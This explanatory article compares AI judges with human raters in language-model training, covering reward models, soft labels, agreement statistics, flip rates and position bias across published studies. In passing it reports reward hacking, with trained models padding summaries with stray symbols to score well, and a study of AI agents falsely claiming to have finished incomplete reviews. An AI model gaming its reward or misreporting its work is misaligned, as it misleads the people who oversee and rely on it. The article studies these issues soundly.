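# AI Feedback and Human Raters: Which Is More Consistent and Less Biased?

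## How AI feedback replaces human raters, and what counts as bias

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to give useful and safe answers, which requires judgements about which of two answers to the same question is better. At first, human raters made these judgements. Today another language model often makes them, both in training and when developers compare finished models. A language model in this role is called an AI judge, AI labeler, or LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

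Price explains much of the switch from human raters to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on this stage of training, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one AI preference costs less than a cent. But the savings are worthwhile only if the AI labels are good, and people who call AI judges "more consistent" or "less biased" than human raters often mean different things by those words.

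### From two answers to a trained model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the three phases of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then sample two answers to a prompt and ask a rater which is better. The rater's recorded choice is called a preference label. One public dataset holds 92,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

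Training produces far more answers than any group of raters could read, so developers use the labels to build a stand-in for the rater. This is the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Developers fit it by making the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The sigmoid function turns this gap into a value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's verdict. If both answers have the same score, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

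In the third phase, reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. Without a constraint like this, a model can learn to produce bad text that scores well, a failure known as reward hacking. Even with the penalty, their trained models often added stray full stops or spaces to the end of summaries. The team suspected reward hacking and removed these symbols before showing the summaries to human evaluators.

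In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge, rather than a person, compares the two answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the first work to train a model this way, describes the rest of the pipeline as "exactly the same as RLHF". Switching to an AI judge can therefore affect the trained model only through the labels.

### How an AI judge produces a label

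Lee and colleagues give the judge a prompt containing instructions, optionally a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then take the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token (a small unit of text) and rescale them to add up to one. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the label is [0.6, 0.4].

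[0.6, 0.4] is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only the winner, as [1, 0]. With a soft label, the training loss counts both outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For [0.6, 0.4], the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the first answer about 0.4 points higher. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training pushes the scores apart for a near-tie just as it does for an obvious case. A single human verdict is also a hard label, unless developers ask for a degree of confidence or pay several people to label the same pair.

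The order of the two answers can influence the judge, so Lee and colleagues prompt it twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the results. They also try having the judge write out its reasoning about the two answers first. They then paste that text into a second prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2".

Bai and colleagues found that when the judge writes out its reasoning, it usually names a winner, so the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1 and are a poor measure of how uncertain the case was. Models trained on such labels drifted towards more extreme responses. The team therefore forced every probability into the range from 40 to 60 percent, which worked better than a range from 20 to 80. When the judge gave no reasons, plain soft labels led to much better results than hard ones.

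A judge can also score one answer at a time. Lee and colleagues test a variant without a separate reward model, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, then rescaled to a range from −1 to 1. For example, if the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1 before rescaling. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this pointwise judging, as opposed to pairwise judging of two answers and listwise judging of several.

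Neither scoring answers individually nor comparing them in pairs is clearly better. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that raters scoring a single answer have nothing to compare it against, so their scores separate similar answers poorly, and that one rater's 5 may be another's 7. Comparisons avoid these problems but can be inconsistent, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also magnify small differences in tone or style, which changed comparisons more often than scores in the team's tests. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that people can also demonstrate what they want, correct a mistake or explain themselves in words, and that a choice between two outputs captures very little of that.

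### Constitutional AI and what it left open

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels only for harmlessness. They trained a single reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the AI judge applied one principle drawn at random from a "constitution" of 16 short principles. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give.

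Crowdworkers then found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harmlessness. The AI labels may not explain this result, because the models also differed in other ways. The Constitutional AI models had first gone through a stage in which a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers. The human labels dated from a period when raters simply picked the more harmless answer, which tended to reward evasive refusals. By the final test, crowdworkers had instructions to prefer answers that explained the model's objections. The work did not directly compare the two sources of feedback, as Lee and colleagues note. They later ran that comparison and found that AI labels performed about as well as human labels.

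After some early debate, AI feedback "became the default", in Lambert's words, but it has not fully replaced human feedback. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preference data performs comparably.

Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those early debates, that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. He presents it as folklore with some intuitive appeal, and it is a useful hypothesis to test against the evidence. But calling labels "less biased" is only meaningful once we specify what they are supposed to match.

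### Four meanings of "less biased"

Lists of judge biases tend to mix different kinds of problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) covers, among others, a preference for answers that are longer or in a certain position, deference to majority opinion whether or not it is correct, failure to notice bad reasoning behind a correct result, and unequal treatment of social groups. Some of these are factual errors, some are distractions, and some are unfair to people.

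An invented example helps to distinguish different kinds of bias. A user asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. Answer A gives only the correct time, "2 hours 35 minutes". Answer B has a friendly opening and sets out the calculation in three steps, but wrongly arrives at 2 hours 45 minutes. Seven out of ten human raters skim the answers and choose B. An AI judge also chooses B, whichever answer comes first, but switches to A when B is cut down to its bare figure. Labelling one answer as written by a man and the other as written by a woman doesn't change the judge's verdict, and neither does swapping the labels.

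| Meaning of "less biased" | Check on this pair | How the AI judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the human majority | Same choice as most raters? | Well: both choose B |
| Unmoved by irrelevant features | Same choice after a change of order or length? | Well on order, badly on length |
| Closer to a verifiable answer | Does it choose 2 hours 35 minutes? | Badly |
| Equal treatment of social groups | Same choice when the authors' sexes change places? | Well |

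A developer who checks only the human majority would report an excellent judge. One who checks the arithmetic would throw it out.

**Closeness to the human majority** is the most common measure. Lee and colleagues convert each soft label into a hard one and count how often it matches the human choice. Many tasks offer little else to measure against. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as when choosing the better of two poems. Metz and colleagues note that where quality is a matter of taste, a true reward may not even exist.

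But the majority of human raters has its own biases. Length influences human evaluators too, and Lee and colleagues adjust their results for it. The majority's judgments also depend on the instructions raters receive. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's final test were told to mark down evasive answers, so an AI judge that perfectly copied the raters behind Anthropic's older harmlessness labels would have looked badly biased to them.

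**Unmoved by irrelevant features** has a precise definition in the work of Tripathi and colleagues. Take a prompt x, an answer y, and a criterion p that the judge has instructions to apply. Now change the answer to y_f by adding a feature f that makes no difference under p. If R is the judge's rating, the judge is distracted whenever

R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p).

The researchers built part of their test from formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords, because a program can check whether an answer complies. They then made compliant answers more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking the format. Outside such a test, whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. Extra length is irrelevant when the question is how many paragraphs an answer has, but a confused student may need the longer explanation.

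This second test has a big practical advantage because nobody has to know the right answer to run it. For the same reason, it cannot show that a judge is right. A judge that gave every answer five out of ten would pass any test of this type, even though its scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers a mathematical limit on the effect of measured biases and adds that the method "makes no claims about absolute accuracy".

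**Closer to a verifiable answer** is the strictest standard, and it applies to the fewest tasks. It works for arithmetic, code that either runs or fails, and formatting rules. It can also directly conflict with the human majority, as on the train question, where no rater can match both.

**Equal treatment of social groups** resembles ignoring irrelevant features, with the author's sex or ethnicity as the feature, but it is listed separately because errors may fall unevenly across groups. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time could still make most of its mistakes on answers about one small group, and its average accuracy would not show this. Agreeing with the majority of human raters doesn't prevent the problem either, since the majority can outvote the people affected.

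### Consistency, agreement and systematic bias

Noise, the other half of the rule of thumb, is easier to define. Medicine has studied it for decades, because two doctors can read the same test differently, and so can one doctor on two days. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) distinguishes the two cases. In AI feedback, consistency is how often one rater, human or AI, gives the same verdict when judging the same item again, and agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict on an item.

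Raw agreement flatters the raters, since two people tossing coins over pairs of answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a case in which two obstetricians, A and C, each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate:

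| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A and C agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, so p_o is 0.85. A calls 30 percent of them abnormal and C calls 45 percent abnormal, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. This figure is fragile because there are so few recordings. If C had called one more of the jointly "normal" recordings abnormal, kappa would have dropped to 0.60. Such fragility makes it a problem that many agreement studies lack confidence intervals, an omission Vanbelle and colleagues criticise.

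For preference labels, the categories are "first answer better" and "second answer better" instead of "abnormal" and "normal". A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent, and nobody could tell from its consistency score that it ignores the content. But its kappa with any human rater whose verdicts vary is exactly zero, because the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

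A judge has a systematic bias when its errors lean the same way each time. Random errors partly cancel when several judgments are combined. If three raters are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70 percent of the time, and adding more raters who make those mistakes would not help.

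AI judges often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had juries of the same model vote on two benchmarks for judges and compared their accuracy with the accuracy expected if their errors were independent. The prediction was typically off by about 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on the other. Accounting for the correlation between errors reduced the typical gap to less than one point.

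Random errors and systematic bias affect training differently. If one label in five is wrong at random, the reward model still fits the labels best by scoring the better answer in a clear-cut pair higher, by about 1.4 points. The noise shrinks the gap between the scores but doesn't change their order. If the labels are biased towards longer answers, the reward model learns to give points for length, and reinforcement learning then makes answers longer to collect those points. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that an AI judge's biases can pass into the preference labels and that the trained model may amplify them.

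## Testing whether a rater gives the same verdict twice

Random errors, unlike systematic ones, partly cancel over many labels, so anyone choosing between human raters and an AI judge needs to know how much of each rater's error is random. A simple test is to show the rater the same pair of answers again, which measures consistency without anyone having to know which answer is better.

### Measuring the flip rate

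To test an AI judge, a developer runs the same comparison many times, keeping the two answers, the prompt and the model version fixed. Each run must produce a new verdict, because some evaluation tools store earlier verdicts and return them when a comparison is repeated. That would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

The flip rate of a pair is the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict:

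flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If 50 runs give 43 verdicts for the first answer, 5 for the second and 2 ties, the flip rate is 1 − 43/50, or 14 percent. The flip rate can't exceed 50 percent with two possible verdicts, or 67 percent when ties are allowed. A judge's flip rate is the average over all pairs, which can hide a few very unstable pairs among many stable ones.

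The developer then changes one setting at a time, starting with the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At a temperature of 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, while at 0 it always takes the most probable one. A judge with the soft label [0.6, 0.4] that answers without writing out any reasoning would choose the first answer in about 60 percent of runs at temperature 1, for a flip rate of 40 percent. At temperature 0 it would choose the first answer every time, although its probabilities haven't changed. A low flip rate at temperature 0 therefore doesn't mean the pair was easy for the judge.

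After testing the temperature, the developer tests the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge model by comparing majority verdicts. The developer checks whether the judge's usual choice on a pair stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and whether a second model usually makes the same choice. A judge could have a flip rate of zero under each of two prompts and still give opposite verdicts under them.

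### The Coin Flip study

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran these tests on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared 29 pairs of answers to tasks such as writing, coding and reasoning, judging each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6 percent, with almost no difference between the models.

Few pairs had a flip rate close to that average. The judges were nearly deterministic on many pairs and close to guessing on a few. The median flip rate was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict every time on more than a quarter of the pairs. But each had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56 percent on one reasoning task.

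At temperature 0, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. One pair still had a flip rate of 50 percent.

Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten pairs, each with two judges). Chance may explain some of these changes, because two sets of 20 runs on a very close pair can produce different majorities even with the same prompt. The two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 pairs (76 percent, kappa 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner.

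Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces noise, with diminishing returns. Yagubyan drew random subsets of the 50 runs and checked how often a subset's majority matched the majority of the full set. A single run matched it 86.6 percent of the time. The match rate rose to about 90 percent with three runs and 95 percent with 11. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90 percent took 15 runs.

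The judges were also inconsistent when scoring single answers. Each judge rated each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, and 45 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between runs on the same answer. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, while the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

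These numbers come from a hard test, because the study deliberately paired answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge will flip less often when one answer is obviously worse. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first, so some of the flips may come from position bias. Both judges came from the same company, and no human raters compared the same pairs.

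The study goes too far when it counts every departure from the judge's own majority verdict as an "incorrect" outcome, and estimates 13.6 of these in a benchmark of 100 questions. If the judge usually picks the worse answer, a run that departs from its majority is correct, and the majority of 11 runs would give the wrong verdict more reliably than a single run.

### Repeats on newer judges

Larger and newer judges usually repeat their verdicts more often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, ten times each at temperature 0. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer on each of 500 user requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark.

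Ayyagari instead defines the flip rate as the share of all pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ. If nine of ten runs favour one answer, Yagubyan's formula gives 10 percent. Ayyagari's gives 20 percent, because 9 of the 45 possible pairs include the odd run. Ayyagari's figure is always between one and two times Yagubyan's.

On this stricter measure, the flip rates were 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's low rate is partly due to the pairs it judged. In a pilot on 80 of the requests, where it compared two closely related Gemini models, Haiku flipped 2.9 percent of the time. In the main experiment, the reference answers came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so many comparisons were probably easier, and the judges also had to give their verdicts in a stricter format. Because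 a judge's flip rate depends on the pairs, developers should measure it on pairs like the ones they want to label.

In theory, a judge at temperature 0 should never flip its verdict. Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that the flips come from rounding in the servers' arithmetic, which can vary with the other requests a server is processing at the same time. The true flip rates could be somewhat higher than the measured ones, because the experiment did not rule out that the cloud service sometimes returned stored results.

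In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned such storage off and had 16 judges repeat comparisons three to five times at temperature 0. They measured repeatability with a chance-corrected coefficient, where 1 means perfect repetition. It averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human preference labels, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from February 2026, scored 0.977 on MT-Bench and 0.978 on JudgeBench. The team suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

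Two other experiments from 2026 suggest how much consistency varies on tasks other than judging preferences. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, omitted it or falsely claimed to have finished. All eight runs gave the same verdict in 91.1 percent of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time, which is a flip rate of 2.3 percent on Yagubyan's formula. In most of the disputed cases, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap.

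*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a language model called Luna checked answers against grading criteria twice and gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 items (86.6 percent). It also tested Jev, a specialised model that outputs the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs, about 3 percent of Jev's verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5.

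That last result is another reason to train on soft labels. If a judge's probability moves from 0.52 to 0.48 between runs, its hard label flips to the other answer, but its soft label barely changes.

Flips also matter less when a developer combines many verdicts. When Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts to rank the ten models, the top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, however, about half of the pairs of runs differed in which models were in the top three or top five.

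Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, mostly based on their makers' marketing or public leaderboard rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of the 15 expected results in every run, but only 8 held up in every run of every judge that tested them. A developer who reruns only one judge would not see this disagreement.

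### Comparing human and AI consistency

The table of evaluators published with *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark from 2023–24, seems to offer a direct comparison with people. Four crowdworkers each compared the same roughly 650 pairs of answers, and the developers ran a range of AI judges on the same pairs. Four rows from the table, in percent, are enough to show how it works:

| Evaluator | Agreement with human majority | "Bias" | "Variance" |
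|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65.7 | 0 | 34.3 |
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 |

GPT-4's variance of 14.6 and the human variance of 34.3 measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-4 is more than twice as consistent as a person.

To get the human figure, the developers check each of four people's verdicts against the most common verdict of the other three, then average the errors. The result measures disagreement between people and equals 100 minus the human agreement of 65.7. To get the AI figure, they run one judge four times and check each verdict against the other three. An equivalent human figure would require the same person to compare the same pair four times, which AlpacaEval's crowdworkers did not do.

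The AI figure also reflects more than chance. The GPT-4 judge runs at temperature 0, but the tool shuffles the order of the two answers, so much of the judge's variance probably comes from order. A weak AI judge can disagree with itself about as often as one crowdworker disagrees with others, as ChatGPT did with a variance of 34.1.

The "bias" column has a similar problem. It is the share of pairs on which the evaluator's most common verdict differs from the most common human verdict. Humans score 0 because they are the standard, and they would still score 0 if all of them preferred the wrong answer. The GPT-4 judge's 28.4 percent is probably an overestimate, as *AlpacaEval* acknowledges, because four verdicts are too few to determine what most people or most runs would choose.

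The figures in the agreement column are comparable because a single human verdict and a single AI verdict are each checked against the human majority in the same way. GPT-4 matched that majority slightly more often than another crowdworker did, at 69.2 percent versus 65.7 percent. This is a point in favour of AI labels if the goal is to match the human majority, but it doesn't measure whether any of the crowdworkers would have given the same answer twice.

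Yagubyan similarly mismatches two measures, listing the judges' 86 percent self-consistency next to published rates of 66 and 81 percent for agreement between different people. The two judges agreed with each other 76 percent of the time, which is a better comparison for those human rates.

### Asking the same person again

Retesting people is harder than retesting an AI judge. It has no memory of its last run unless someone puts that run in the prompt, but a person may recognise a pair and repeat the earlier answer from memory. Researchers therefore wait before asking the person again, and in the meantime the person's mood or taste can change.

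*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few papers to directly measure whether people give the same preference labels twice. Participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive, on a scale from "much better" to "about the same". Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. Judgments that an answer was only slightly better were so unstable that the researchers dropped them from a later test of models and kept the "much better" ones.

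A person who chose between two options by tossing a coin would repeat their choice half the time, so 68 percent is not impressive. If each person has a stable preference on every pair and departs from it at random, equally often each time, a repeat rate of 68 percent means that one verdict in five departs from that preference, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. By the same calculation, Luna's 86.6 percent means that about 7 percent of verdicts do.

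The comparison favours AI judges, but only weakly. Only ten people took part, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The participants were also choosing answers by personal taste, while Luna was checking answers against written criteria. None of these studies retested people and AI judges on the same pairs, as a proper comparison would.

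People can be much steadier on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. The paper reports that each annotator's ratings were highly stable, even though different annotators' overall ratings correlated at only 0.467. Since people can be consistent and still disagree with each other, a good part of AlpacaEval's 34.3 percent may be real differences of opinion, which a developer may want to keep instead of averaging away.

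*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. It defines temporal consistency as the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same response. If this share is near 0.5 on a two-way choice, the annotator probably has no opinion, and the label records an answer that the question itself produced. The paper also defines consistency across different framings of a question and different orders of the answers. These measures are close to the tests developers run on AI judges, so one protocol could cover both kinds of rater.

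*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests testing raters without exact repeats, by checking whether their choices fit together. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and choosing C over A is a sign of instability. This saves labels because each comparison is new and useful in itself. But the paper presents only the theory, and a rater who always chose the longer answer would pass the check despite that bias.

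### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

If people are noisier than AI judges, developers can compensate by asking more people. In the earlier example, three independent raters were each right 70 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 78 percent of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five raters, the figure rises to 83.7 percent.

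If an AI judge is right on 78 percent of items and always repeats its verdicts, one verdict from it is about as accurate as a vote among three people, and much cheaper. Five verdicts from it are no more accurate than one, because all five are the same. A vote among five people is more accurate than the judge, even though each person is less accurate and less consistent than it is.

If a judge's verdict on a pair varies between runs, taking the majority verdict helps only when the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on that pair. With 11 runs, majority voting raises a 70 percent chance of the right verdict to 92 percent, but lowers a 40 percent chance to 25 percent.

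Majority voting helps people less than the example suggests when they share a weakness. On the train question, seven out of ten raters skimmed the answers and preferred the wrong one. With raters like these, a majority vote of three would be right only 22 percent of the time, and a vote of five only 16 percent. The case for human votes therefore depends on people making different mistakes. That is more likely on a factual question that some raters can answer than on one where a friendly opening misleads most of them.

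### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Researchers have found AI judges that are highly consistent but still poor substitutes for human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then rated how thoroughly the model had dealt with each step of the legal test, using the Court's own reasoning as a reference.

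The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with several raters and ordered scales. For thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. But the individual AI judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the AI judges share a pattern of their own, and that their agreement with each other isn't evidence that they agree with people.

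The students' alpha was only 0.09, even though they gave scores within one point of each other 87 percent of the time. Nearly all their ratings were high, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement, and alpha corrects for chance agreement. The low alpha also makes their average an unreliable standard. By the usual formula for averaged ratings, even a flawless judge would correlate with the average of these three raters at just under 0.5, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable.

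Also, the AI judges agreed with each other on only some criteria. On conciseness, their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. The judges and students did agree on the practical question of which of three prompts produced the best legal analysis. The Raina study is therefore good evidence that AI judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people, but weaker evidence that the judges were wrong.

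*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) has a much firmer human standard. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.967. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored every answer three times with the same instructions.

LLaMA gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3 percent. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA was also more lenient than Qwen, with scores that averaged 23 points above the human ones. On mathematics, its correlation with human scores was only 0.026. Repeating LLaMA's judgements would not make them more accurate, since its errors barely change from run to run.

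Both judges are small and dated, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, so Tiwari's correlations are weak evidence of how well a frontier judge would do. But more recent judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with a coefficient of 0.992 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where the correct answers are known, its kappa with those answers was only 0.289. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but had a kappa of 0.841, so a developer who chose between them on repeatability alone would pick the less accurate judge. Qwen 3 8B also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges in the study, and rerunning a comparison with the answers in the same order reproduces that error.

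## Testing for order effects

A swap test can detect position bias, which rerunning the same prompt does not detect. The developer asks the judge about the same pair twice, once with answer A first and once with answer B first. A judge that responds only to the content will choose the same answer both times. If the judge instead chooses the same position both times, its choice depended on the order.

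### Rate and direction

Suppose judges X and Y each compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders, and each judge's choice changes with the order for 20 pairs. X picks the first answer both times in 19 of those pairs, while Y does so in ten and picks the second answer both times in the other ten. Both judges have a 20 percent rate of order-dependent verdicts, but only X leans toward one position. Over 200 runs each, X picks the first answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Y.

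A lean like X's is a systematic bias, but Y's changed verdicts could be random flips, which would also occur if the answers stayed in the same order. To check for this, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, also reran some comparisons without swapping the answers. On MT-Bench questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its most common verdict in 96 percent of these reruns, but it chose the same answer in only 82 percent of swaps. Random flips can therefore explain only some of the verdicts that changed after a swap.

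### Judges of 2023 and 2024

Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using pairs of summaries. The large model chose the same position both times on 18 percent of pairs, the small model on 21 percent and the extra-small model on 56 percent. In these cases, the large model chose the first summary 94 percent of the time, while the small and extra-small models chose the second 91 and 99 percent of the time.

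The extra-small model's 56 percent was not the result of random guessing, because its choices favoured one position. A judge that tossed a coin in every run would choose the same position twice on half of the pairs, but it would favour the first and second positions equally often. The pairs were probably not very hard, because the team had kept only summaries where the human rater was confident about which was better.

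Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the test as hard as possible. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and asked three judges to compare them:

| Judge | Consistent after swap | Favours first | Favours second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
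| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining runs had formatting errors. Part of Claude's bias came from the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" rather than the order of the answers. When the team renamed the assistants, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2 percent and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. GPT-4's results barely changed.

How often a judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped depends heavily on how close the two answers are in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with answers from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8 percent of pairs. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts after a swap on 46.3 percent of pairs when the two chatbots being compared were close in quality, and on 5.0 percent when they were far apart. With ChatGPT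 as the judge, the figures were 82.5 and 52.5 percent. The prompt explicitly told both models not to let the order affect their verdicts.

Shi and colleagues found the same relationship across 15 judges, but the way they measured the quality gap weakens their evidence. They used how often the judges preferred one model to the other, and counted each verdict that changed with the order as half a win for each model. A judge that is easily swayed by order will therefore make two models look close in quality, whatever the real gap between them.

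Consistency also depends on the type of question. Zheng and colleagues report consistent verdicts on 86 percent of maths and coding comparisons, but only 42 percent for writing and 36 percent for the humanities. This is awkward for developers, who most need a judge for tasks like writing, which have no answer key.

The direction of a judge's order bias is harder to predict than its size. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, strongly favoured the second answer in Wang's test but the first in Zheng's. Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no order bias on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. A developer can't correct for a judge's bias using a published figure, because a new prompt or task may reverse the bias.

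### Whether newer judges have improved

The strongest judges are now much less sensitive to order, but many cheaper ones are not. Norman and colleagues ran swap tests on 17 judges in spring 2026. The order changed the verdict on an average of 9.9 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 17.3 percent of JudgeBench pairs. The averages hide large differences:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
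| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 13.7% | 19.6% |

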